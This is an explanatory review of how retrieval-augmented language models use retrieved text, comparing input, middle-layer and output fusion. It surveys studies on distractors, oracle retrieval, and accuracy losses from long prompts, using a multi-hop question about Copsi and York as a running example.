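# Retrieval in the prompt and retrieval at each prediction: how language models reason with retrieved text

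## In what ways can retrieved text enter a language model's computation?

Retrieval augmentation lets a language model use an external collection of text while it runs. Without it, a model has only its parameters, the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns input into output. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) gives two standard objections to storing facts in parameters: updating the parameters is expensive, and it is hard to trace where a fact came from. With a searchable collection, an editor can replace a document, and a reader can check the one that the model used. A retrieved document must then influence what the model writes, which it can do at several points in the computation.

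Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each layer, a vector called the hidden state represents the text up to a given token. Attention, the operation that connects positions, updates the vector at one token with a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) divide language modeling into two problems, turning the text so far into a vector and predicting the next word from that vector. They suspect that the first is easier.

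Researchers usually score the predictions by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a text it did not train on. Lower is better. A perplexity of 16 means that the model's average uncertainty was about that of a choice among 16 equally likely tokens.

A retriever searches a collection of text called the datastore. *A Survey on RAG Meeting LLMs* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two families of retriever. Sparse retrievers match words. The classic example, BM25, ranks passages by the terms they share with the query and gives rare terms more weight. Dense retrievers turn the query and the passages into vectors and return the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. Both kinds normally rank a passage high because it resembles the query, so they can rank a useful passage too low when it doesn't.

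*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) gives an example of a multi-hop question, one that requires linking separate facts. It asks which two rivers meet in the town where Copsi went to live when he became earl of Northumbria. The prompt ends with "The two rivers are", and the model has to continue. The answer depends on two facts. William the Conqueror made Copsi earl in 1067 and sent him back to York, and York stands where the Ouse meets the Foss. An encyclopedia has both facts, but in different articles, and the question doesn't mention York, which links them.

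### Three places for the text to enter

*Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) sorts retrieval-augmented models by whether the retrieved text enters at the input, in the middle layers, or at the output probabilities. Fan and colleagues use the same division, as does *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025).

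The simplest way to add retrieved text is through the model's input. The retriever fetches passages, a program pastes them into the prompt beside the question, and the model runs as it would on any other text. When the search happens before the model starts answering, this is called retrieve-then-generate, which is what most people now mean by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Adding text to the input requires no access to the inside of the model. Fan and colleagues note that this makes it the usual choice for closed commercial models, where users can't access the middle layers or the output probabilities. However, the model has to process the passages again for every question, and the prompt has a maximum length.

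For the Copsi question, the retriever would have to return the articles on Copsi and York. The article on Copsi is easy to find because the question contains his name, but the one on York is harder because a description of a town where two rivers meet fits many places. If the retriever returns both passages, attention has to link "York" in the Copsi passage to the York passage, and from there to the rivers. A model that learned York's rivers in training needs only the passage about Copsi.

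The original RAG system depended on that shortcut more than modern RAG systems do. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) retrieved several hundred-word passages from Wikipedia for each question, but their generator read the question with one passage at a time. The system then averaged the predictions, weighting each by the retriever's score for the passage. In one version, a single passage had to account for the whole answer. The other version, RAG-Token, averaged the predictions at every token, so different passages could supply different words. In either version, the generator would never have read the Copsi and York passages in the same run, so attention could not have connected them, and the missing fact would have had to come from the parameters. The parameters do sometimes supply missing facts. On Natural Questions,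 a set of factual questions, the system answered 11.8% correctly in the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer.

In intermediate fusion, a separate encoder turns the retrieved passages into vectors, and some of the model's middle layers attend to those vectors. Asai and colleagues give the example of RETRO, a model that searches again after every 64 tokens (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021, *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*). The passages take up no room in the prompt, so the model can draw on many of them. But someone has to add and train the new layers, which rules out the method for a model offered only through an API, an interface that takes in prompts and returns text. The Copsi question is just as hard for the retriever, because RETRO looks for passages similar to the text it has just processed, and that text does not mention York.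 If the model received both passages, it would have to combine them in its middle layers.

Output interpolation combines retrieved information with the model's output probabilities, without changing its layers. In the nearest-neighbour language model (kNN-LM) of Khandelwal and colleagues, the datastore has one entry for every token of a corpus, pairing the token with the hidden state for the text before it. At each prediction, the kNN-LM finds the k stored contexts most similar to the current one and uses the tokens that followed them to form a second set of probabilities. It then takes a weighted average of these and the probabilities from the underlying language model (the base model). Retrieval therefore supplies only weighted candidate next words, and no layer processes the passages they came from.

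On the Copsi question, this search happens at the blank. The datastore contains a sentence saying that York lies at the confluence of the rivers Ouse and Foss, and the model needs the entry for "Ouse" in that sentence. But sentences about other towns have similar wording up to that point and then name other rivers. The York entry should stand out only if the hidden state at the blank already reflects York, so the base model has to answer the first half of the question by itself. Geng and colleagues use the example to illustrate two failures. An irrelevant document can raise the probability of a random wrong answer, and a relevant document can be retrieved without raising the probability of "Ouse".

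Some newer systems fit the three places less well. *From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He et al., 2026) describes a method that encodes each retrieved document as a small set of extra parameters, so the text enters the model's weights. It also describes trained memories, which are separate networks that learn in advance to reproduce what a retriever would have contributed. A trained memory needs no search at prediction time, but its prediction is still combined with the base model's at the output.

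### How much text, and how often

Besides the place of entry, Asai and colleagues separate two further choices: the size of the retrieved unit and the frequency of retrieval.

A hundred-word passage usually contains a fact and its context, along with much that the model does not need. A single token means little by itself, but Fan and colleagues consider token retrieval better suited to rare patterns and to text unlike the training data. Small units require very large datastores. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages, while the English Wikipedia corpus that Khandelwal and colleagues used comes to about 2.9 billion entries, one per token.

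A system can search once before it starts to answer, every few tokens, at every token, or only when some signal suggests that it needs to. According to Asai and colleagues, more frequent retrieval tends to improve results but requires more computation. Hu and Lu (2024), in *RAG and RAU*, classify systems by how the retriever and model interact. In some systems the retriever runs once before the model, in others the two alternate, and in a kNN-LM they run in parallel until their outputs are averaged. Hu and Lu report that researchers turned to alternation because a single exchange was not enough for multi-hop problems. In the Copsi example, once a first search has returned "York", a second search can look for York's rivers directly. A kNN-LM searches far more often, but each search looks for the next token, so it looks up where Copsi lived only if the text being written reaches that point.

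Asai and colleagues place the three systems as follows:

| System | Retrieved unit | Place of entry | Frequency | Training of retriever and model | Datastore size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG (the 2020 system) | Passages | Input | Once | Joint | Billions of tokens |
| RETRO | Passages | Middle layers | Every k tokens | One after the other | Trillions of tokens |
| kNN-LM | Tokens | Output | Every token | Independent | Billions of tokens |

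### From joint training to prepending

The table lists joint training for RAG, but this has since become unusual. According to Asai and colleagues, retrieval in language processing began with particular tasks. DrQA, a question-answering system from 2017, combined a word-matching search engine with a neural network that read the results. Researchers then tried to combine the two components more closely by training them jointly or in sequence. *REALM* (2020) describes one of the most thorough attempts. The training signal passed back through the search, with millions of candidate documents at each step, so that the retriever could learn to fetch documents that improved the model's predictions.

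Updating the retriever during training took a lot of computation, because each change put its stored document vectors out of date, and a large collection has many vectors to recompute. Lewis and colleagues avoided the problem by freezing the part of the retriever that encodes documents and training only the part that encodes questions, along with the generator. Borgeaud and colleagues froze the whole retriever, and said this let them work at the scale of trillions of tokens. So researchers were already training the retriever and generator more separately while they were still designing special architectures for them.

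Large general-purpose models such as GPT-3 came next, and few people could retrain them and many could reach them only through an API. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, put retrieved documents in front of a model's input without changing the model or training it further. They measured large gains in language modelling across several model sizes and kinds of text. Asai and colleagues describe a general shift from building retrieval-augmented models to adding retrieval to finished ones. The kNN-LM does not quite fit this history, since it worked with a finished model but came out in 2019, before most of the jointly trained systems. Prepending became the widespread method because it was easy and it helped, but that doesn't show whether another design would reason better over the same text.

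### The charge of "shallow interactions"

Asai and colleagues write that prepending text to an off-the-shelf model, though convenient, leads to "shallow interactions" between the retriever and the model. The symptoms they name are that models make statements the retrieved text does not support, get distracted by irrelevant passages, and have trouble handling information from several pieces of text. The last symptom bears most directly on Copsi. They call for the retriever and the model to interact more closely in both training and use, and they list intermediate fusion and output interpolation among the designs worth pursuing.

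The position paper argues that shallow interactions cause the three symptoms, but it does not test this. It cites other researchers' studies for the symptoms and runs no experiment that holds the evidence fixed while varying only how it enters the model. For the trouble with several pieces of text, it cites the RETRO paper, whose own model takes in retrieved text through its middle layers. A comparison would support the argument better if a model with the right passages in its prompt failed to combine them and a more tightly coupled model succeeded with the same passages.

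Prepending is "shallow" as far as training goes, because neither component has adapted to the other, but the word fits the computation much less well. Text in a prompt passes through every layer of the model, and attention can relate any word of it to any earlier word. A kNN-LM retrieves from its datastore at every token, but the results affect only the final probabilities. Borgeaud and colleagues criticize this design, writing that plugging retrieval in at the output without further training "limits the model's ability to reason about the retrieved text". If they are right, one of the remedies on the list would make the Copsi question harder to answer than it is with two passages in a prompt.

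## How well do models reason over passages that contain what they need?

When a system with retrieval gives a wrong answer, the score alone doesn't show whether the retriever missed the evidence or the model had it and failed to use it. A better retriever won't help a model that can't combine the articles on Copsi and York when it has both. To separate the two faults, researchers give the model the needed evidence themselves, a condition called oracle retrieval, and count the questions it still gets wrong. They can then add distractors, which are passages that are on the topic but don't help, and measure how many more questions the model gets wrong.

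### One question under four conditions

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, built a test of this kind called DeR2. It came out in February 2026 from ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance, and M-A-P, an open-source research community. Doctoral students wrote the questions from theoretical papers published in their own fields between 2023 and 2025. One question asks for the running time of an algorithm that learns part of a neural network, and another for a black-hole solution in a modified theory of gravity. For each question, the writer listed the concepts, theorems and formulas needed to solve it, then chose papers that contain them, plus some distractors. Each question comes with an average of 6.5 papers, none of which states the answer, so the model has to derive it.

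Fourteen models, all from 2025, answered the questions under four conditions. These are the scores in percent, with three of the models shown separately:

| What the model receives | Average of 14 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 55.9 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 49.3 |
| Relevant papers and distractors | 51.2 | 71.1 | 53.7 | 40.0 |
| Relevant papers only | 62.9 | 71.4 | 68.3 | 52.0 |
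| Needed concepts, written out | 75.4 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 72.4 |

For the Copsi question, writing out the concepts would mean giving the model the two facts it has to link. The relevant papers would be the two encyclopedia articles, and the distractors might be articles on other earls and other river towns.

With the concepts written out, the average model still falls 24.6 points short of a perfect score. It has every fact it needs, so most of this shortfall comes from failed reasoning. Replacing the list of concepts with the papers that contain them lowers the score by another 12.5 points, because the model now has to recognise which ideas in a paper matter and work out how to apply them. Ying and colleagues call this drop a retrieval loss, although the model is given the right papers without having to search for them. In a retrieve-then-generate system, it would count as a failure to use the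 retrieved text. Adding the distractors lowers the score by a further 11.7 points.

In one of the published failures, DeepSeek-V3.1 had to count the equations in an algebraic system built from three permutations, which are reorderings of the numbers 1 to 4. The concepts in its prompt described how to construct the system, but the model made up a shortcut instead. It counted the places in each permutation where a smaller number follows a larger one and added the counts, which gave 4 rather than the correct answer, 7.

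Oddly, 12 of the 14 models did worse with the full set of papers than with no papers at all. For some the drop was tiny (0.3 points for Doubao 1.8, ByteDance's own model), but Gemini 3 Pro lost 10.5 points. The other two models improved, GPT-5.2 from 65.8% to 71.1% and Gemini 3 Flash from 60.5% to 66.0%. With the distractors removed, all 14 models did better with papers than without.

Ying and colleagues attribute the drop to a failure to switch modes, in which a model abandons a workable argument from its own knowledge and then fails to build one from the papers. They also had a model compare the written reasoning of five of the systems with the experts' lists of concepts. On average, the five used 28% of the needed concepts when given only the question, and the same share when they also had papers, with or without distractors. With the list of concepts in the prompt, they used 69%. The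 relevant papers still raised the five systems' average score by 6.5 points, so the count must miss some of the ways the papers helped.

### Doubts about the design

The question writers tried to make sure that models couldn't answer unaided. An offline model, such as DeepSeek-R1, had to fail each question all three times without the concepts, and to both succeed and fail at least once with them. Yet the 14 models average 55.9% with the question alone. Most are newer and stronger than the screening models, which explains some of this, but the marking probably explains more. The grader, a model from ByteDance's Doubao family, could award quarter marks and was instructed to give half marks to an answer that captured the core idea but contained noticeable errors. It also weighed the quality of the reasoning. So 55.9% doesn't mean that the models got more than half of the questions right.

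The screening may also have biased the comparison. Removing questions that a model could answer unaided should make the papers look more useful. But another rule had the opposite effect, because it let in questions that the screening model had failed even with the papers. If that model solved a question every time with the concepts, the writers could retest it with the full set of papers and keep the question if the model failed at least twice.

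The way the papers were given to the models also had problems. A model opened papers one at a time from a list of files and could stop before it reached one that it needed. A program also cut long texts to 30,000 characters by removing the middle. Theoretical papers are often longer than that, and their derivations tend to be in the middle. In one published failure, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the cut had removed a derivation, and it took the formula from a later section. Its black-hole solution lacked the term for electric charge. Ying and colleagues attribute the error to the model ignoring the matter field mentioned in the question. That seems fair, but the cut may also have contributed.

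The prompts also differed. The prompt with papers included instructions not to guess and to answer only once confident, which the question-only prompt lacked.

These doubts apply most to the comparison between the full set and no papers, because the prompt, the file access and the truncation all changed at once. The measured effect of distractors is more reliable, since the conditions with and without them used the same prompt, tool and truncation. That effect varies widely between models. Distractors lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 14.6 points and GPT-5.2's by only 0.3. GPT-5.2's score did fall by 12.4 points when papers replaced the list of concepts, though truncation may account for part of that drop.

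### Small models and weak passages

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, put much simpler questions to much smaller models. Half the questions came from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia. Pandey first ran each model without retrieval and sorted the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong. In the oracle condition, Pandey then placed a passage containing the answer first in the prompt. The largest model in this condition was Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model with 7 billion parameters. With the oracle passage, it correctly answered 14.6% of the questions it had previously got wrong, but it failed on 42% of those it had previously got right. With passages from an ordinary dense retriever, it correctly answered only 8% of the first group and failed on 51% of the second. The smaller models did worse still.

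Because the 7B model could answer only 18.5% of the questions without retrieved passages, the oracle passages produced a net gain of 4.2 points. Ordinary retrieval produced a net loss of about 3 points.

The 14.6% doesn't prove that small models can't use what they read, because many of the oracle passages may not support the answer. Pandey accepted any passage that contained the answer as a string of text. The passages came from a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet 75.6% of the questions had a match. A sample that small would seldom include the article a question is about, so most of the matches are probably chance mentions. For example, a passage can contain the name Andrew Lloyd Webber without saying who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*. When one of the models replied that it couldn't tell from the context who wrote that music, Pandey counted a failure, but the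 reply may have been a correct reading of the passage. Refusals like this made up 24% of the 7B model's failures. Pandey also repeated the analysis without the lowest-scoring 15% of the oracle passages, and the results changed by at most a point. This check doesn't resolve the problem if many of the remaining passages have the same fault. Even a relevant passage would rarely be enough on its own to answer a multi-hop question.

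The exact-match scoring was also strict, because it rejects a right answer inside a longer sentence. Accepting such answers raises the 14.6% to about 21%. Exact match may also exaggerate the damage done by passages, if a model answers with just a name from memory but writes a full sentence when given a passage.

Compression and the wording of the prompt seem to be less serious concerns. The Qwen models ran with their parameters compressed to four bits, which can harm a model, but Llama 3.1 8B, which ran at 16 bits, also did worse with ordinary retrieval than without it (17.5% against 24.0%). The standard prompt told models to answer from the context, which might have kept them from using what they learned in training. But when Pandey told a 3B model to use the context only if it helped, its score rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%, still below the 19.5% it scored with no passages. So the passages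 did make small models miss questions they could answer without them, though the exact share is uncertain.

Retrieved passages can hurt more capable models too. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, tested an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on an Android device. It retrieves three passages from medical guidelines and gives them to Gemma 4 E4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. On cases that Kenyan nurses wrote, each with a list of facts a good answer should contain, the assistant's answers covered 33% of those facts without passages and 28% with them. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the marking criteria, passages lowered the score by 0.01 for the 4B model and by 0.10 for a 33B model. The 0.10 drop is large, since scores without passages ranged from about 0.05 for the smallest models to 0.27 for the best.

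Ren concludes that retrieval on the device is essentially solved and that the model is the weak point. The study's figures support only part of this. A better retriever raised the share of useful passages for the Kenyan cases from 27% to 40% but hardly changed the answers, which suggests that the model is a weak point. But even with the better retriever, the three passages averaged 2.13 on a relevance scale from 0 to 6, where 3 means a passage has something useful in it, so the models were mostly reading weak passages. A larger model has more knowledge of its own for a weak passage to displace, which would explain why the larger models lost more.

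Two queries about the same patient show how much the answers depended on the passages. When the query mentioned "severe nausea", the retriever found a section on treatment, and the answer named several drugs. When the query used the clinical term, "hyperemesis gravidarum", the retriever found a definition, a student exercise and a general section that named no drugs. The answer then recommended "an antiemetic" without naming one.

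Ren also ran an oracle test, using passages that another model had graded as nearly or fully relevant. Gemma 4 contradicted the passages or added unsupported claims in roughly 3% of its answers, about the same rate as a model with 397 billion parameters. Rechecks of small samples gave much higher rates, which Ren attributes to long answers that went beyond three short passages. The test measures only whether an answer stays within its sources, so an answer that leaves out the crucial point still passes.

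*MemArena* (2026) tests more directly how well small models reason with complete evidence. It is a benchmark for personal assistants that run on a device and answer from a record of past sessions. With all the relevant records in the prompt, the models scored between 25% and 70% on the reasoning questions. One model's score rose from 28.0% in the basic setup to 64.5% with complete evidence, so missing evidence accounted for about half of its errors in the basic setup.

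### When the missing evidence does more harm

*A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives enough figures to separate failures of retrieval from the models' failures to use what was retrieved, on a set of 436 questions about combustion science. Several models answered an average of 23% of the questions correctly without any context, and 87% when given only the passage that each question came from. When a retriever chose five passages from a collection that contained every source, the average was 58%. The retriever found the source passage for 43.7% of the questions. The models answered about 70% of those correctly, and about 50% of the rest.

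This lets us split the 29-point gap between 87% and 58% into two parts. When the source passage was there, accuracy was still 17 points below the 87%, presumably because of the four other passages beside it. Weighted by how often the source was there, that shortfall accounts for about 7 of the 29 points. The other 21 or so come from questions where the retriever missed the source, so on these questions missing evidence lowered accuracy roughly three times as much as trouble using it. The questions favour retrieval, because Yang and colleagues kept only those that GPT-5 got wrong without the source and right with it. Irrelevant passages also lowered average accuracy slightly here, from 23% to 21%.

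Work on agent memory gives stronger evidence that errors come mainly from the retriever. An agent that holds many conversations stores notes or transcripts and searches them later. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) combined three ways of storing conversations with three ways of searching them, and asked GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about what the speakers had said. Depending on the combination, the model got 11–46% of all questions wrong because the search retrieved too little information, and only 4–8% wrong because the model failed to use relevant text. Average accuracy ranged from 57% to 77% across search methods and varied much less across storage methods.

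Those figures are shares of all questions. Among errors alone, failures of use made up about one in eight when the system stored plain transcripts and searched them by matching words, and about one in three with the best search method. Their share rose because retrieval failures fell while the number of failures of use barely changed. Yuan and colleagues tested one model on one benchmark and used other models to judge both the answers and the causes of failure. Their conclusion that retrieval deserves the effort holds for the retrievers they tried, but it would weaken as retrievers improve.

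Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar split for multi-hop questions in *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding*. They inspected 200 of their system's wrong answers on HotpotQA. In 74.5% of them, the retriever had found no document with the needed evidence. In 21%, the model had the complete evidence but reasoned badly. The remaining 4.5% came from a step that selects and orders pieces of the retrieved documents. The system answers between 42% and 59% of HotpotQA questions correctly, depending on the model, so reasoning errors with complete evidence would affect roughly 9–12% of all questions.

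That last step matters more than one would expect from its 4.5%. When Li and colleagues replaced it with plain selection by similarity, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 42.2% to 27.4% with the same retriever and model. Choosing the right sentences from documents already retrieved could count as either finding evidence or using it, so studies that classify it differently will attribute errors to different components.

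Counting failures this way also favours the model. When an inspector finds that the evidence was missing, the case is recorded as a retrieval failure without testing whether the model could have used the evidence. The model would have got some of those questions wrong anyway. *OA-RAG* (2026) names retrieval as the main bottleneck because models usually cited the needed evidence once they had it, in at least 95% of multiple-choice questions and at least 78% of open ones. This reasoning has a related problem, since a model can cite the right passage and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

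Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Most questions about a past conversation ask for something that a speaker said. Once the right lines are in the prompt, little reasoning remains, so nearly all the difficulty is in finding them. The papers in DeR2 never state the answer, and a model that has found all the relevant theorems still has to apply them. Poor scores will therefore tend to be attributed to the retriever on lookup tests and to the model on derivation tests. The models' prior knowledge also matters. Retrieval more than doubled the scores on combustion, where the models had known little, whereas in DeR2 they did fairly well on the question alone, so their scores had more room to fall.

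### Results on later models

In October 2026 two studies of newer models reached opposite conclusions. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of their questions were about news articles and required two to four separate facts. For these, the retriever found at least one of the needed passages far more reliably than it found all of them, which is also the difficulty with the Copsi question.

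Banerjee and colleagues also tested the joining of facts by itself, by placing two related facts at random among unrelated sentences and asking a question that required both. In texts of 10,000 characters, every frontier model they tested gave the right answer and cited the right lines in at least 98% of trials. So strong models can now join facts as the Copsi question requires, at least in a short text where nothing resembles the evidence. The comparison in the study's title is less direct, because the models that read long texts worked from a selection guaranteed to contain every needed article, while the retriever had to search the whole collection. Banerjee and colleagues warn against treating this as an equal comparison. They also sampled only 50 of the news questions.

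Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, found the opposite for facts that change. Old web pages stay online after the facts change, so a search returns several versions. One of their examples is the record for Album of the Year wins at the Grammys. An old page lists two people tied on four wins. A newer page lists Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins, which is true but answers a narrower question. A model that simply uses the latest page gets this wrong.

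Their method avoids the bias in counting failures. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the search had found the needed evidence, then ran the model again with only that evidence, supplying whatever the search had missed. If the model still failed, they recorded a failure to interpret the text. If it succeeded, they ran it again with all the search results plus any missing evidence. If it then answered wrongly, they concluded that the other results had misled it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best models in the study, failed mainly after retrieval, and mostly because conflicting pages misled them. The automatic diagnoses agreed closely with human checks.

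Search still helped all 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested. It raised GPT-5.4 from 48.6% to 70.1%, since many of the answers were too recent for the model to have learned in training. A model can gain a lot from retrieved text even when most of its remaining mistakes come from how it uses that text. The questions lean towards hard cases, and the most difficult group came from a benchmark whose creators had reworked each question until frontier models consistently failed to answer it.

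Distractors that don't contradict the evidence seem to reduce the strongest models' accuracy much less. *VELD-QA* (2026) tests models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on questions about long documents whose evidence is partly visual. It compares giving a model exactly the pages it needs with giving it the three pages that a retriever ranks highest. Leaving aside questions about charts, strong models lost accuracy when the retriever missed a needed page, but the extra pages did no measurable harm when all the needed ones were among the three. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, lost accuracy even when it had all the needed pages.

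GPT-5.2 had already shown the same resistance in DeR2, though it lost accuracy when it had to work from papers instead of written-out concepts. These three tests of later models cover facts, comparisons and short chains of inference. They don't require a model to turn a theorem in a paper into a working derivation, so they don't show whether newer models still do worse with papers than with written-out concepts.

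## Why does putting passages in a prompt limit reasoning over them?

In DeR2, models often failed even when given papers that contained everything they needed, so putting the evidence in a prompt doesn't ensure good reasoning over it. Researchers have proposed four explanations for weak reasoning over retrieved text. The retriever may choose text that resembles the question instead of text that helps answer it. The model may perform worse when the prompt is long. It may process the passages too superficially. The retriever and the model may also never have been trained together.

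### Text that resembles the question

*Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* (BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy, 2022) gives the example of a question about what type of body Phobos is. The answer is a moon, and three statements lead to it: Phobos orbits Mars, Mars is a kind of planet, and moons orbit planets. Only the first mentions Phobos. A retriever that ranks statements by similarity to the question will rank one about where Phobos got its name above the other two, just as it would tend to pass over York in the Copsi question.

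Their main tests used EntailmentBank, a collection of science questions that each come with up to 25 statements. Up to 12 of these were needed for the answer, and the rest were distractors, mostly about things the question mentions. BehnamGhader and colleagues set the number of statements each retriever picked. The best one, a dense retriever called Contriever, got 47% of them right, and DPR, another widely used dense retriever, got only about 15%. The retrievers had so few statements to choose from that the size of the pool can't explain their misses.

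BehnamGhader and colleagues then had Flan-T5, an instruction-following model with 250 million parameters, answer from the statements Contriever retrieved. For 290 of the 340 questions, Contriever missed at least one necessary statement, and Flan-T5 answered 19% of these correctly. It had every necessary statement for the other 50 but still answered only 34% correctly. They conclude that the retriever causes more of the failures than the language model does. The comparison may exaggerate the retriever's share, because a question that needs few statements is easier to retrieve for and probably easier to answer.

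Some of those failures were correct answers that scored low because the scoring counted only the words an answer shared with the reference. BehnamGhader and colleagues read 50 of Flan-T5's answers to an easier version of the task, in which a single statement contained the answer, and found that 32% were correct but scored low. Model size also mattered. Given the text Contriever retrieved, a version of Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 51.8% on word overlap, not far below the 59.7% it scored when given the single statement. A larger model can apparently make up for much of what the retriever misses, perhaps because it has already learned a lot of school science.

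The same experiments give a reason to prefer prompts to some other designs. REALM scores each retrieved statement separately, and giving it more of the necessary statements didn't improve its answers. For example, when asked which season Andy, who lives in the southern hemisphere, probably has in August, REALM answered "in southern hemisphere". It copied this from one statement, although it also had a statement that August falls in winter there. The kNN-LM didn't improve with more statements either. It came last at answering questions, which it wasn't trained to do, and also at picking the true sentence from a set of up to five, which is closer to what a language model normally does. Flan-T5, which can relate the statements in its prompt to one another, did improve when given more of them.

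### Long prompts

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the necessary ones are included, but it also lengthens the prompt. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that models used evidence less well when it was in the middle of a long prompt than when it was near either end, an effect they called "lost in the middle." Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether a longer prompt hurts performance even when the evidence is well placed and the model can find it.

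The researchers took short problems from GSM8K (school maths), MMLU (general knowledge) and HumanEval (programming), and wrote an exercise in which the model had to add three of 50 listed numbers. They put each problem's facts at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to copy out the facts and the question word for word.

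Llama 3.1 8B copied 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly with or without the essays, but its accuracy on them fell from 63% to 39% when the essays were included. Its accuracy on the sums fell from 96% to 11%. Mistral 7B's accuracy on the programming tasks fell from 35% to zero, even though its copying improved. Du and colleagues summarise the losses as 13.9% to 85%, but their detailed results, in percentage points, include some smaller losses.

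A model that can copy the facts on request doesn't necessarily look them up properly when it solves the problem, and the essays could have distracted it. Du and colleagues therefore removed the distraction in steps. First they replaced the essays with blank space. Then they moved the blank space to the front, so that the facts stood right beside the question. Finally, they put the filler back in the middle but masked it, which means that the model could not attend to it at all. These are the losses at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points, for the two models on the four tasks:

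| Filler | Average loss | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Essays between facts and question | 41 | 12–85 |
| Blank space between facts and question | 24 | 7–48 |
| Blank space before the facts | 14 | 7–20 |
| Masked filler between facts and question | 26 | 8–50 |

Distracting content explains part of the damage, since blank space did less harm than essays. But masking the filler did not help further, even though the model then attended to the same words as in the short prompt and only the distance between the facts and the question differed.

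"Length alone" is a slightly misleading name for this effect, because Llama and Mistral encode position as the distance between tokens. If the masked filler had come before the facts, the model would have done almost the same computation as for the short prompt, however long the input. So the harm must come from either the distance between related pieces of text or the attention that goes to visible filler. In one published example, 25,000 spaces separate the facts from the question. The model correctly writes that x2 equals 100, then three lines later writes that it does not have the value of x2.

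Three commercial models, tested only with blank space, lost less accuracy on most tasks. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on the sums at any length. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini did better at school maths with the spaces than without them. Claude's accuracy on MMLU fell from 82% to 15%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form.

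As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model first copy out the relevant parts of the long prompt, then answer in a new prompt containing only the copied text and the question. On school maths problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions that required finding the right documents among many. It also gained 2 points at the shortest length tested, 4,000 tokens, so copying may help for reasons besides length. The method fails if the model copies the wrong text. Du and colleagues didn't report the smaller models' results on the document questions, because those models' copying errors lowered the scores.

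These results matter most for systems that retrieve whole documents. Five or ten passages of 100 words each come to roughly 1,000 tokens, less than the 3,750 tokens of the shortest filler tested.

Irrelevant text also makes newer models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, check their work less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long extracts from Shakespeare in front of olympiad maths problems. All five models they tested wrote less reasoning and lost 2.5 to 9.8 points of accuracy. The largest cut in reasoning, 74%, came on a set of science questions when the irrelevant text was an earlier question and answer.

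The model would have done most of the missing reasoning after finding a first candidate answer. Rodionov and colleagues tested whether the irrelevant text was responsible by taking pieces of nearly finished reasoning, deleting the last 64 tokens and letting the model write 64 new ones. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning in 46% of cases, compared with 21% when they removed the Shakespeare.

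A prompt that demanded maximum effort barely changed this. Fine-tuning a 7B model on problems with irrelevant text in front helped more. The model then reasoned at almost its normal length despite the Shakespeare, but the Shakespeare still lowered its score by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the fine-tuning. So the shorter reasoning can explain only part of the lost accuracy. Retrieved passages, unlike the Shakespeare, are usually on the topic of the question, so they may affect a model differently.

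Other tests also show that models still do worse on long inputs. In *LEAPS* (2026), models recalled facts almost as well from 128,000 tokens as from 8,000, but they got steadily worse at tracking things that change during a text as inputs grew. *ATLAS* (2026) compares 26 models on inputs of up to a million tokens. Models that reason before answering lost a smaller share of their score as inputs grew, though Claude Opus 4.5 dropped 12 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. *CL-bench* (2026) tests how well models use material they must learn from the prompt, and every model did worse with longer material at both high and low reasoning effort. Longer material also contains more to learn, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

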